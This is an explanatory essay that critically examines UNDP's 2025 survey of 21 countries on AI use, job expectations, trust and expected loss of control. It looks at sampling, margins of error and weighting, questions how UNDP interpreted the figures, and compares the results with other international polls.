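# What People in 21 Countries Told UNDP About AI: The Survey Behind the 2025 Human Development Report

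## Who was asked, what were they asked, and how?

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is the UN agency that works on poverty and development. Its Human Development Report Office, which has editorial independence from the rest of the agency, publishes the Human Development Report, a long study with a new theme in each edition. The 2025 edition, UNDP's *A matter of choice* (the Report), came out on 6 May 2025 and is about artificial intelligence (AI). Its lead author is Pedro Conceição, who has directed the office since January 2019. The World Bank's short biography, *Pedro Conceição*, lists his earlier posts at UNDP, including chief economist for Africa, and his publications on inequality and the economics of technological change.

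The office's best-known product is the Human Development Index (HDI), a score from 0 to 1 for each country. It combines life expectancy at birth, schooling (the years adults have had and the years a child starting school can expect) and gross national income per person. UNDP uses fixed cutoffs to sort countries into four HDI groups: low (below 0.550), medium (0.550 to 0.699), high (0.700 to 0.799) and very high (0.800 and above). In the 2023 figures, Iceland has the highest score, 0.972, and South Sudan the lowest, 0.388.

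Conceição and his team write that politicians and the press mostly watch the supply side of AI, meaning which firms and countries are ahead and whether their systems are safe. The Report is about the demand side, the people who use AI. The team's main reason for surveying people comes from the history of electric motors. When the motors first became available, factories that just replaced the steam engine with one gained almost nothing. Productivity rose only decades later, once owners had rearranged the factory floor around many small motors. If AI's effects also depend on what its users choose to do with it, as the Report argues, it helps to know what they do with it now and what they expect.

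The report office and UNDP's Chief Digital Office commissioned a survey and brought in the polling firm GeoPoll. According to the methodology note in UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Interviewers telephoned people in 19 countries, and people in Germany and the United States filled in a web questionnaire. National samples ranged from 1,000 people (Germany, Greece, Nigeria) to 1,034 (South Africa), for a total of 21,214. The survey used 36 languages.

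### The countries

UNDP picked the 21 countries to cover the HDI groups and the regions of the world. The Report's statistical annex sorts them as follows, with each country's 2023 HDI in brackets.

| HDI group | Countries | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Germany (0.959), Australia (0.958), United States (0.938), Republic of Korea (0.937), Japan (0.925), Greece (0.908), Türkiye (0.853), Russian Federation (0.832) | 8,047 |
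| High | China (0.797), Brazil (0.786), Egypt (0.754), Tunisia (0.746), South Africa (0.741), Fiji (0.731), Indonesia (0.728), Kyrgyzstan (0.720) | 8,125 |
| Medium | Bangladesh (0.685), India (0.685), Comoros (0.603), Nigeria (0.560) | 4,036 |
| Low | Pakistan (0.544) | 1,006 |

Pakistan, in the bottom row, is the only low HDI country in the survey, so UNDP had little choice but to merge the low and medium groups, as it does in most of its charts. Pakistan is also unrepresentative of the low group. It ranks first among the 26 countries that UNDP classes as low, and its score is only 0.006 short of medium. GeoPoll interviewed nobody in Ethiopia, Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo or the countries of the Sahel. When the Report describes what respondents in "low, medium and high" HDI countries expect, its evidence for the low group comes from about a thousand people, all in Pakistan.

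The other boundaries are fairly arbitrary too. China misses the very high group by 0.003, and a slightly lower cutoff would put it in the same group as Germany and Japan. Some regions are also barely represented. Brazil is the only country from Latin America and the Caribbean.

### The questions and the people who answered

UNDP's *AI & Human Development Survey 2025* (2025), the questionnaire, has 19 questions. (The numbering runs to 21 but skips 9 and 20.) Six are about the respondent: age, gender, education, work status, occupation and whether a health problem limits daily activities. That leaves 13 for everything else:

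- five on familiarity and use, including how much people know about AI, how often they have used it and what they expect to use it for over the next year
- one on whether AI tools sound like someone from the place where the respondent lives
- three on agency, which here means felt control over one's own life, now and in five years
- three on trust, in other people, in the government's use of AI and in AI systems themselves
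- one, in three parts, on what AI will do to the respondent's work

The questionnaire is short, as telephone surveys generally have to be, and respondents mostly choose from fixed answers. The interviewer never explains what AI is. Some questions mention ChatGPT, Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot as examples, but respondents who had never heard of any of them had to work out the meaning alone. People in Comoros and Korea may well have understood "AI" differently.

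The answers are also self-reports. The survey covers only perceptions, expectations and experiences, and has no data on what governments plan to do, according to the report office's answers in a UNDP webinar Q&A document, *Human Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). GeoPoll ran the survey once, so it can't show a trend.

UNDP counts 10,650 women, 10,405 men and 40 people of another gender among the respondents. This total of 21,095 is 119 fewer than the sum of the country samples. UNDP doesn't explain the gap, which is too small to change any result. The youngest respondents were 15. About 6 percent were aged 15 to 17, 35 percent were 18 to 35, 39 percent were 36 to 59, and 21 percent were 60 or older. Roughly a quarter had no more than primary schooling, and about a fifth had a university degree.

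The data on work are less complete. Of the respondents whose work status UNDP could classify, 42 percent had a job or worked for themselves. The rest were students, pensioners, homemakers, unemployed people or "other". Fifty-six percent of all respondents have no occupation on record, so any result by occupation leaves out most of the sample. This matters because the survey focuses heavily on people's expectations about their jobs.

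### How GeoPoll found them

In a note to the Report, UNDP writes that the survey "primarily employed randomized telephone polling". But in the methodology note, it writes only that the telephone interviews used random digit dialling "in some cases", with quotas for age, gender and education.

In random digit dialling, a computer generates telephone numbers, so anyone with a phone can be reached, including people who aren't on any list. This makes the telephone sample random. With quotas, interviewers keep calling until they have enough people in each group, such as women over 60 with primary schooling, so that the final sample matches the census on those traits. But quotas don't control who within each group picks up and agrees to talk to a stranger about AI. If those who agree are more curious about technology than those who hang up, the sample will overstate interest in AI, and balancing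 by age and gender won't correct this.

UNDP does not say which countries GeoPoll dialled at random, or what GeoPoll did in the others. According to a footnote, GeoPoll used random dialling to reach people "beyond pre-existing contact lists". This suggests, but does not confirm, that the numbers came from such lists in the other countries. The methodology note also gives no response rates, so readers cannot tell from it how many people refused.

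People without a phone could not take part. That would hardly matter in Germany, where people answered online anyway, but it does in Pakistan, Nigeria or Comoros. People without phones tend to be poorer, older and more rural, and in South Asia they are more often women. A quota for women doesn't correct this, because all the women who fill it have phones. People without phones are also among the least likely to have used a chatbot, so the survey probably overstates how many people in the poorer countries use AI.

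UNDP says it preferred the telephone because trained interviewers with a fixed script keep a short survey consistent across very different countries. It used web panels in Germany and the United States, citing cost, speed, falling response rates to telephone polls, and the established use of web panels there. It describes both panels as probability-based, meaning that the operator selects members by chance instead of just taking volunteers. These are decent reasons, and a good web panel may well be better than a telephone sample in which hardly anyone answers.

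Germany and the United States, the two countries surveyed online, are both in the very high HDI group. They supply 2,005 of its 8,047 respondents, about a quarter, while everyone in the other groups spoke to an interviewer. People tend to give more agreeable answers to an interviewer than in an online survey, particularly on questions about confidence and trust. If Germans and Americans look more sceptical than Indians or Nigerians, the survey method could explain some of the difference, though it is hard to say in advance how much. One check is to drop Germany and the United States and see whether the other six very high HDI countries, which were surveyed by telephone, still differ from the other groups. If they do, interview mode can't be the whole explanation.

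### What a thousand people can tell

Suppose GeoPoll had drawn a simple random sample of 1,000 people in a country and half of them gave a certain answer. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points either way. In 95 of 100 such samples the result would fall within 3 points of what a full count would show. The margin shrinks a little for answers further from 50 percent: at 20 percent it is 2.5 points. It grows when comparing two countries, because both results carry error. A gap between two countries with 1,000 respondents each has to exceed about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

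Those margins are best-case numbers. Weighting usually widens them, and the formula assumes a random sample, but quotas and refusals make the sample less random. The formula also leaves out errors unrelated to chance, such as missing people without phones. Still, plus or minus 3 points is a fair minimum for a single country, and it is small enough to distinguish a country where 30 percent trust something from one where 60 percent do.

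Estimates for smaller groups within a country are less precise. The survey has 1,215 respondents aged 15 to 17, an average of 58 per country, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points. It has 886 people in farming, an average of about 42 per country, with a margin of 15 points. Results for such groups are useful only when UNDP pools them across many countries.

Pooling countries shrinks the margin of error to 1.4 points for the 5,042 respondents in the low and medium HDI groups, and to 0.7 for the whole survey. But these margins cover only the chance involved in selecting people within the chosen countries. For conclusions about low and medium HDI countries in general, the sample is in a sense only five countries, and the choice of those five could matter a lot. If the true percentages for some question varied between countries with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is not extreme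 for opinions about technology, the average of five randomly chosen countries would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. That is more than six times the standard error from sampling 5,042 individuals. UNDP didn't pick its countries at random, so even this is only a rough guide. A difference of 4 or 5 points between HDI groups doesn't deserve much attention, unlike a difference of 20 points.

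On its survey page, UNDP describes the survey as "representing 63% of the world's population". That figure is the share of the world's people who live in the 21 countries, about 5.1 billion out of roughly 8.1 billion. It doesn't measure the survey's accuracy, and it would be the same if GeoPoll had called ten people in each country. India and China account for more than half of it. It also includes everyone under 15, whom GeoPoll did not interview and who make up around two fifths of Nigeria's population.

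### How the countries add up

Many of the Report's charts carry the note "Based on pooled data for 21 countries", which means that UNDP combined the answers before calculating percentages. There are at least two ways to do this. One gives every country equal weight, while the other weights each country by its population, so that a respondent in India represents far more people than one in Fiji.

The choice of weights can change the results a good deal. With equal weights, Comoros, which has fewer than a million people, counts as much as India, which has 1.4 billion, and a bar labelled "low and medium" is an average of five quite different countries. With population weights, India makes up about two thirds of that group, so the bar mostly reflects India's answers. China similarly makes up about two thirds of the high group.

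UNDP makes clear how it averaged across countries for only one figure, the nearly 4 in 10 respondents who expect AI both to take over parts of jobs and to help people do them. In a note, UNDP calls this a simple unweighted average in which each country's response counts equally. In its profile of the respondents, UNDP writes that "all the results are weighted" but doesn't give the method. Those weights may only correct each country's sample for age, gender or education, or they may also scale countries by population. The methodology note and the notes under the Report's main survey charts don't specify which.

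Equal weighting seems the more likely reading, though this is an inference. UNDP explains its weighting in only one case, and there it describes equal weighting. The country samples are also almost the same size, so pooling them without adjusting for population would give roughly the same result. UNDP has published the data file, questionnaire and survey metadata, so anyone who needs a particular pooled figure can calculate it both ways and compare the results.

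## How much did people use AI, and what did they expect it to do to their work?

The first chart in the Report compares how many people had used AI in the past month with how many expected to use it within a year. It covers education, health and work, which match the parts of the HDI.

| HDI group | Used AI in the past month (%) | Expected to within a year (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
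| Low and medium | 14.4 | 66.1 | 51.7 |
| High | 23.6 | 68.9 | 45.3 |
| Very high | 19.0 | 45.9 | 26.9 |

UNDP and others have wrongly reported the survey's figures for AI use as shares of people. UNDP sums up the left-hand column as AI use by "about 20 percent of respondents". Its press release, *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* (2025), says around one in five people already use AI. *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development?* (Conceição, 2025) says around 20 percent of respondents around the world were using it. The technology newsletter Tech Brew (2025) reported that only 14.4 percent of people in low and medium HDI countries had used AI in health, education or work.

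### What "about 20 percent" measures

According to the note under the chart, UNDP averaged the percentages of people who used AI for education, health and work. Suppose 10 percent of people in a country used AI for health, 20 percent for education and 30 percent for work. The average is 20 percent, but the share who used AI for at least one of the three could be between 30 percent, if all the health and education users also used it for work, and 60 percent, if nobody used it for more than one.

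The share of people who used AI for at least one of the three purposes must be between one and three times the average for those purposes. That puts it between 14 and 43 percent in the low and medium group, 24 and 71 percent in the high group, and 19 and 57 percent in the very high group. The true figures are almost certainly above the bottom of these ranges, which would require exactly the same people to use AI for all three purposes.

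The average also leaves out most of the uses listed in the questionnaire, UNDP's *AI & Human Development Survey 2025* (2025). The omitted uses include social media, virtual assistants such as Siri, government services, banking, navigation and entertainment. Someone who used AI every day for any of these, but not for education, health or work, is not counted in the 20 percent.

Another question comes closer to what most readers would mean by using AI. Interviewers asked how often people had used tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot in the past 12 months. UNDP gives the answers by life stage, in percent:

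| | Never | Once a month or less | Once a week | More than once a week | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 13 | 21 | 20 | 42 | 4 |
| Working | 30 | 25 | 17 | 22 | 6 |
| Not working | 39 | 22 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
| Retired | 55 | 17 | 11 | 9 | 8 |

Combining these rows with the number of respondents in each group, which UNDP publishes separately, gives about 58 percent who had used such a tool at least once in the past year, about 36 percent who used one at least weekly, and 20 percent who used one more than once a week. The calculation leaves out the roughly 17 percent of respondents with no recorded work status. "One in five" is about right for frequent users, but only by coincidence. The 58 percent includes people who tried ChatGPT once and never went back, and it is probably too high for the poorer countries, where the survey could not reach people without phones.

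Students and working people used AI mostly for education and work, while the other two groups used it mostly for entertainment and health. UNDP attributes this partly to schools and employers, which shape what their members use. Age must also matter, since most retired people are old and most students are young.

Estimates of use also depend heavily on whom a pollster asks. The Report cites a survey of workers in 27 countries in which almost half used AI every day in 2024. In UNDP's own survey, only 22 percent of working people used it more than once a week.

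### The expected jump

Conceição calls the rise from about 20 percent to about two thirds the more surprising result. Some of the rise comes from the survey questions.

The biggest problem is that the question about past use covers 30 days, while the question about expected use covers 12 months. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash once a year would answer yes to the 12-month question but, in most months, no to the 30-day one. Expected use would therefore be higher than past use even if nobody changed their habits.

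The health item is also worded differently, as "healthcare services or applications" for past use and "medical advice" for future use. Someone who types their symptoms into ChatGPT may not think of that as a healthcare service, but would probably recognise it as medical advice. The past and future wordings are closer for work ("work-related tools or software" and "work tasks") and for education.

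The questions about past and future use also differed in format. Respondents picked past uses from a list, but rated each future use separately on a scale from "not at all likely" to "very likely". People generally say yes more often when an interviewer asks about each item separately. UNDP doesn't say which ratings it counted as expected use. It presumably included "somewhat likely", which is a weak commitment, as well as "very likely".

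A fairer comparison would use 12 months on both sides. If every country counts equally, the expected figure across all 21 is about 60 percent, compared with the 58 percent who had used an AI tool in the previous year. These numbers still don't measure the same thing, because the 58 percent covers use for any purpose and the 60 percent is an average over three particular purposes. People did expect to use AI for more things than before, but the increase looks much smaller than a tripling. UNDP's *AI and jobs* (2025), a later press release, also goes too far in writing that two thirds "globally" anticipated using AI within a year. That figure leaves out the very high HDI countries, and with them included it is about 60 percent.

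The differences between HDI groups are in some ways more reliable than the levels, because everyone answered the same two questions. Past use was higher in the high group than in the very high group, so it doesn't simply rise with development. The gap between the very high group and the low and medium group is 4.6 points, small enough that a different choice of countries could have reversed it.

The share of people who expected to use AI was at least 20 points lower in the very high HDI group than in the other groups. Germany and the United States, where people answered online, can't account for the whole gap. Even if nobody in either country had expected to use AI, the other six very high HDI countries, all surveyed by telephone, would average 61 percent with equal weights, still below the 66 and 69 percent of the other groups. If 30 percent of Germans and Americans had expected to use it,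 the other six would average 51 percent. Age may explain part of the remaining gap, because pensioners used AI least, and countries such as Japan and Greece have many more pensioners than Nigeria or Pakistan. The chart doesn't adjust for age.

### Men, women and education

At every level of education, a larger share of men than women reported using AI for work, and the share rose with education. UNDP's chart gives no exact values, but its axis stops at 35 percent, so even among men with university degrees, no more than about a third had used an AI tool for work in the past month. The chart pools all 21 countries, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds "across all Human Development Index groups", as its title says.

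The chart's gap between men and women may partly reflect who has a job. UNDP doesn't say that it excluded people without jobs, who can't use AI for work, and in countries such as Egypt and Pakistan far fewer women than men have paid work. Limiting the chart to working people would make the gap easier to interpret, and anyone can do this with the respondent-level file on UNDP's *Explore and download survey data* page (2025).

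In a poll of 1,200 students and professionals in the Dominican Republic, UNDP found that 38.6 percent of men and 35.7 percent of women used AI for work, a difference that chance could easily produce in a sample of this size. Women were more likely than men to use it for educational and professional training platforms, at 50.6 percent versus 42.3 percent. The poll isn't a sample of the country's population, so its finding that 68.9 percent used AI more than once a week is weak evidence about Dominicans in general.

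Other evidence suggests that jobs don't fully explain the gap. UNDP cites research by Otis, Delecourt and others, who found that women used generative AI less than men even when the researchers improved access to it.

### Three statements about jobs

Interviewers read out three statements about work and asked how likely each was, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" with "neutral" in the middle. The table gives the percentage of people who expected each one, as reported by UNDP. The overall productivity figure is calculated here from the group figures, with every country counting equally.

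| Statement | UNDP's label | Low and medium | High | Very high | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will increase your productivity at work" | Productivity | 69.5 | 69.7 | 54.0 | 64 |
| "AI will help you find new job roles that currently do not exist" | Augmentation | 63.8 | 68.6 | 51.6 | 61 |
| "Your current job will be significantly changed or replaced by AI" | Automation | 56.9 | 57.5 | 40.0 | 51 |

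People in the very high group were less likely to expect either good or bad effects from AI. In wealthier countries, 40 percent thought AI might replace them, compared with 57 percent in the low and medium group. A reader of UNDP's October 2025 release would conclude that people in rich countries were more worried about replacement, because it compares that 40 percent with the 70 percent in low and middle-income countries who expected AI to make them more productive.

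The labels fit the statements loosely. Augmentation normally means that AI helps people do their work better or do more of it, which is closer to the productivity statement. UNDP's augmentation statement is about new job roles, and its phrase "help you find" is ambiguous. Some respondents may have pictured new kinds of work, and others an AI tool that searches for vacancies. Someone who expects to lose their job would have good reason to agree with the statement if they read it the second way. UNDP nevertheless describes the six in ten as people who expect AI to affect their employment "positively", and Davies (2025) repeated this in the Euronews article *Human development has slowed but AI could save us all*.

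The automation statement covers both jobs that change a lot and jobs that disappear, so an accountant who expects to spend her days checking AI output and a translator who expects to be out of work would both answer "likely".

The percentages also include people who didn't agree. In the note under the chart, UNDP explains that it counted everyone who answered "likely" or "very likely", plus half of those who answered "neutral". The overall figures of 61 and 51 percent seem to follow the same rule, because averaging the three groups by their number of countries (5, 8 and 8) gives exactly those numbers. (Weighting the groups by population would give about 64 and 54, which is further evidence that UNDP weights countries equally.)

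The chart doesn't show how many people were neutral. If more than about 2 percent were neutral on automation, fewer than half of respondents called it likely, and the press release's "half of respondents worldwide" depends on the rule for counting neutral answers. The majority who called augmentation likely would disappear only if more than about 22 percent were neutral, which is possible on a five-point scale.

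It is also unclear how people without jobs responded to a statement about "your current job". The printed questionnaire has no instruction to skip them and no "don't know" option, although the interviewers' script may have had both. If interviewers put the statement to pensioners and students, "neutral" would have been a natural answer, and half of those answers would have been counted in the 51 percent.

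### Where the 13 percent comes from

UNDP writes in its press release that "only 13 percent" of respondents fear AI could lead to job losses. The questionnaire has no question about fear, or about job losses as such, so the number must come from something else.

The likely source is the overlap between the automation and augmentation answers. UNDP reports that nearly 4 in 10 respondents expected both. Taking that as 38 percent, the rest follows by subtraction:

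| | Expected augmentation | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected automation | 38 | 13 | 51 |
| Did not | 23 | 26 | 49 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

Thirteen percent expected automation without augmentation. The table is consistent with an endnote to the Report, where UNDP writes that most people who expected any change to their jobs expected both kinds (here 38 of 74), and that among those who expected only one kind, roughly twice as many expected augmentation as automation (here 23 against 13). In a later chart, UNDP calls automation without augmentation "expected replacement" and gives values between about 11 and 15 percent for the different occupations. UNDP doesn't explain the 13 percent in its press release, but it very likely refers to this same group.

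If so, the 13 percent figure doesn't mean what the press release claims. It would exclude a translator who is certain of losing his job but thinks AI will help him find a new kind of work, and include an accountant who is confident of keeping her job but sees no new roles for herself. The survey results are consistent with almost any share of people expecting to lose their jobs, up to about 51 percent.

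The overlap may be somewhat inflated. If the two answers were unrelated, 31 percent of respondents (61 percent of 51 percent) would have agreed with both, but the actual figure is 7 points higher. UNDP attributes this to people who think AI will change a great deal, who would naturally agree with both statements. But some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Because all three statements assume that AI will do something, such people would raise every figure in the table of statements, and the overlap too. UNDP could have checked for this by including an opposite statement, such as that AI will make no difference to the respondent's job.

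### Productivity and experience

UNDP writes in the overview that the more people use AI, "the more confident they feel in its ability to increase productivity". It plots this confidence for five age groups against an index of AI use for the three HDI purposes in the past month, this time counting only "likely" and "very likely" answers.

That wording suggests that experience with AI builds confidence in it, which may be true. It is at least as plausible that people who expect AI to help them are more likely to start using it, or that both use and expectations depend on the job. A programmer can do more with a chatbot than a bricklayer can, and so has more reason to use one and to expect it to help. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time or give some of them access to AI at random.

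UNDP also cites the 2024 Ipsos AI Monitor, a 32-country poll by the research firm Ipsos, which gives some support to the finding that hopes were higher in poorer countries. Among people under 35, nearly 60 percent in China, Indonesia and Peru thought AI would improve their job within five years, compared with fewer than 30 percent in Japan, Korea and Canada. Ipsos asked a different question and interviewed mostly online, so the difference between richer and poorer countries isn't just a product of UNDP's telephone interviews.

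### Occupations

UNDP also plots expected automation and augmentation in each country for seven occupation groups, from professionals to farm workers. It interprets the results as showing that people across occupations and HDI levels expected both, though more expected augmentation.

Each dot on that chart represents about 63 people on average, because only 9,325 respondents have a recorded occupation, according to UNDP, and they are spread over 21 countries and seven occupational groups. That gives each dot a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Even if every group in every country held exactly the average view, with augmentation 10 points ahead, chance alone would put automation ahead for about one dot in eleven. The dots together include enough people to make the general tilt towards augmentation believable, but a single dot includes too few to support a claim about, say, clerical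 workers in Tunisia.

Pooling the countries gives firmer numbers. Between 30 and 46 percent of each occupation group expected both automation and augmentation, which UNDP calls "transformational change". UNDP singles out clerical workers, whom people often describe as especially exposed to automation, but the share of them who expected such change, almost 40 percent, was practically the same as for all respondents. "Expected replacement" varied even less between occupations, with a total range of about 4 percentage points. With roughly 1,300 people in an average group, two groups need to differ by about 2.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

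## Why did people in richer countries trust AI less and expect to lose control?

People in very high HDI countries expected less from AI at work than people elsewhere, and in at least four of these eight countries only a minority trusted it. UNDP measured trust by asking people how confident they were that AI systems are currently "designed to act in the best interest of society". They could answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all confident, or say they didn't know.

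Bloomberg reported some of the country results before UNDP published them. The figures below come from Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025), which repeats Bloomberg's figures, and Ammachchi's *UNDP: China Tops Global Trust in AI*, on the news site Nearshore Americas.

| Country | HDI group | Confident (%) | Survey mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | High | 83 | Telephone |
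| Japan | Very high | 65 | Telephone |
| Kyrgyzstan, Egypt | High | Over 60 | Telephone |
| India, Nigeria | Medium | Over 60 | Telephone |
| Pakistan | Low | Over 60 | Telephone |
| Australia, Greece | Very high | Under 50 | Telephone |
| Germany | Very high | 42.5 | Web |
| United States | Very high | 37.5 | Web |

The percentages presumably combine "very" and "somewhat" confident, so they may include many lukewarm answers. The two articles also loosely describe the question as being about whether AI will benefit society, while UNDP asked about what AI systems are designed to do now. A German who thinks companies build chatbots mainly to make money could answer "not very confident" and still expect AI to do a lot of good.

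The Nigerian figure is uncertain. *Investigating Artificial Intelligence Digital Sovereignty in Mobile Shopping Apps* (2026), a case study of Nigeria, reports survey results in categories much like UNDP's and puts confidence in AI at 48 percent. It isn't clear that these are UNDP's data. If they are, "don't know" answers could explain the difference. If over a fifth of respondents had no opinion, 48 percent of all respondents would be more than 60 percent of those who had one. That many "don't know" answers is plausible, since nearly 41 percent of respondents had never knowingly interacted with AI. Leaving those answers out would make trust look higher, especially in countries where many people know little about AI.

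### Control now and in five years

The survey measures agency with two questions. The first is how much "freedom of choice and control" people feel they have over the way their lives turn out, on a scale from 1 to 10. The second is how much they expect to have five years from now, "as digital technologies, including artificial intelligence, become more integrated into daily life". UNDP counts answers from 8 to 10 as high control.

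| HDI group | High control today (%) | High control expected in five years (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 44.6 | 45.8 | +1.2 |
| High | 56.5 | 57.5 | +1.0 |
| Very high | 45.4 | 32.1 | −13.3 |

People in the richest and poorest groups felt about equally in control of their lives at the time of the survey, but they differed in how much control they expected to have. The two small rises are practically no change, although a participant in UNDP's February 2026 webinar took them to mean that people in poorer countries expected to gain control. UNDP didn't correct this in its answer.

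The 13.3-point drop is large, but it doesn't show that most people in rich countries expected to lose control. If 13.3 percent of respondents moved from 8 to 7 and everyone else gave the same answer, the drop would be just as large, yet the group's average would fall by only 0.13 on the ten-point scale. The number of people who expected less control could also be much higher than 13.3 percent. The measure only captures moves across the line between 7 and 8, so it misses anyone who went from 6 to 3, and people who moved up across the line cancel out people who moved down. The drop may also include people who answered 8 for today and "don't know" for the future. UNDP doesn't explain how it treated such answers.

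It is also hard to say how much of the drop is about AI. The second question mentions digital technologies in general, and people thinking five years ahead may also worry about their health, their pension or their country's politics. A 75-year-old could expect to have less control at 80 for reasons unrelated to AI. UNDP nevertheless describes the expected loss as "due to" AI in the title of its chart by age. It could have checked this by asking a random half of respondents about the next five years without mentioning technology.

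UNDP's chart divides each HDI group into five age groups, from 15–24 to 60 and over. At every level of development, older people expected less control and younger people were more optimistic. The groups below very high HDI barely changed overall, so gains among younger people must have offset losses among older ones. Tech Brew noted that people of all ages in the very high group expected to lose control.

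Trust has a similar age pattern. According to UNDP, 68 percent of younger people but only 48 percent of older people were confident that AI systems are designed to act in society's best interest. These figures pool respondents across countries, and older respondents are more common in rich countries, so some of the age gap may reflect differences between countries.

### Do other surveys find the same gap?

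Several other surveys have found more favourable views of AI in poorer countries, although none used UNDP's question. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the one closest in time to UNDP's, surveying over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

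Emerging economies had the highest levels of trust. In Australia, only 30 percent thought the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. That fits with UNDP's finding that only a minority of Australians trusted AI, even though GeoPoll surveyed Australians by phone and the Melbourne team surveyed them online.

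The Melbourne study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), probably exaggerates the gap between richer and poorer countries, because it surveyed members of research panels online in every country. Nearly all Australians are online, so an Australian panel can represent most of them fairly well. In a country where many people have no internet access, panel members tend to be younger, better educated and more urban than everyone else, and so are probably keener on AI.

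Pew Research Center (2025) avoided much of this problem. Besides its American samples, it surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 other countries from January to April 2025. It interviewed people by telephone in richer countries and face to face in others, such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, so it could reach people there who had neither a phone nor an internet connection.

Pew Research Center found that no more than three in ten adults in any of the 25 countries it surveyed were mainly excited about the growing use of AI. That sounds far gloomier than UNDP's result for India, where over 60 percent were confident in the aims of AI's designers, but the two surveys asked different questions. Pew let people say they were equally excited and concerned, and many did. UNDP's trust question has no middle option, so people with mixed feelings had to choose a side or say they didn't know. Being excited about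 AI is also different from being confident in its designers' aims.

National income is a poor guide to how much people in a particular country trust their government to regulate AI. In a Pew survey reported by IT-Online, a South African news site, a median of 55 percent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The figure was 89 percent in India and 74 percent in Indonesia, but also 72 percent in Israel, which is rich, and only 22 percent in Greece. The low Greek figure may reflect distrust of the government in general more than distrust of its handling of AI.

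Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more positive about AI on average, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62 percent of Britons said products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with 50 percent of people across all 32 countries. Only 29 percent of Britons said such products excited them.

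These regions don't match UNDP's HDI groups, since Asia includes Japan and Korea as well as India and Indonesia. Like the Melbourne team's panels, Ipsos's mostly online interviews miss many poorer people.

A smaller poll by the public relations firm Edelman (2025) found an even starker contrast. In China, 54 percent of people embraced the growing use of AI and 10 percent rejected it, compared with 17 percent and 49 percent in the United States. Brazilians also leaned towards embracing it, while Germans and Britons leaned against it. Five countries are too few to establish a general link with development, but the contrast between China and the United States matches UNDP's.

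In 2026, the charity Restless Development worked with Makerere University and the University of Cambridge to survey young people in Angola, Kenya, India, Nepal, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, a group that most of these polls reach poorly. The researchers wrote in Stuff, a South African technology magazine, that nearly 80 percent of participants expected AI to improve their education and learning. This suggests that UNDP was right about high hopes in poorer countries. But the survey included no rich country for comparison, and young people were more hopeful than older people in UNDP's data.

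In many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, more people agreed in 2025 than in 2022 that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The level of trust UNDP measured around the end of 2024 may therefore be out of date, even if the difference between countries remains.

### Possible explanations

The Report says the causes of the gap in expected control "remain unclear" and suggests that greater exposure to AI in rich countries might be one. In the webinar document, UNDP adds that people there may have more experience of advanced automation, be more aware of algorithms making decisions, and hear more public debate about privacy, surveillance and job losses. It suggests that people in poorer countries may see AI as a way to get education, healthcare and financial services that are otherwise hard to obtain. UNDP calls this only one way to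 view the differences and asks for more research.

If exposure means using AI, this explanation doesn't fit the survey well. Past-month use for education, health and work was higher in the high HDI group than in the very high group, yet people in the high group expected no loss of control. Older people used AI less than younger people but were more pessimistic about it.

The exposure explanation has better support if exposure means hearing about AI. Pew Research Center found that around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 percent in India and 12 percent in Kenya. But 65 percent of people in Japan told UNDP they were confident in AI, so hearing a lot about it evidently doesn't always lead to distrust, and the effect may depend on what people hear.

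A related idea is that people in poorer countries trust AI because they haven't yet had much experience of its faults. This doesn't explain China well, since it had the highest trust in the survey and is one of the world's main producers of AI. Gillespie's team also reported, in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), that people in advanced economies have less AI training and literacy than people in emerging ones. This seems to contradict Pew's finding that people in richer countries have heard more about AI, but the samples probably account for part of the difference. An Indian on an online research panel is likely to know much more about AI than the average Indian Pew interviewed at home.

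The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that people who know more about AI are more optimistic about government use of it, which is further evidence that trust doesn't come mainly from inexperience. It also found that people who trust their government tend to be more positive about AI, but that countries with high trust in public institutions aren't necessarily more positive about it. A pattern among individuals can disappear or reverse across countries, so correlations between national averages can't establish why individuals trust AI.

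UNDP's suggestion that people in poorer countries have more to gain is easier to believe. It fits their high expectations of using AI for medical advice and education, and the hopes of the young people in the Restless Development survey. But it explains optimism about services better than it explains the control results. If people thought AI would give them more control over their lives, the share expecting high control should have risen by more than about one point.

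Poorer countries' younger populations account for some of the gap in trust, but probably not most of it. Suppose 35 percent of respondents in a rich country and 10 percent in a poor country were old, and everyone else was young. With confidence at 48 percent among the old and 68 percent among the young, the two countries would differ by only 5 points. Even if every Chinese respondent had been young and every American respondent old, the age difference would produce a gap of 20 points, less than half the actual 45.5. Trust was high in Japan, which has one of the world's oldest populations. Age can't fully explain the results on control either, because even the youngest people in the very high HDI group expected to lose control.

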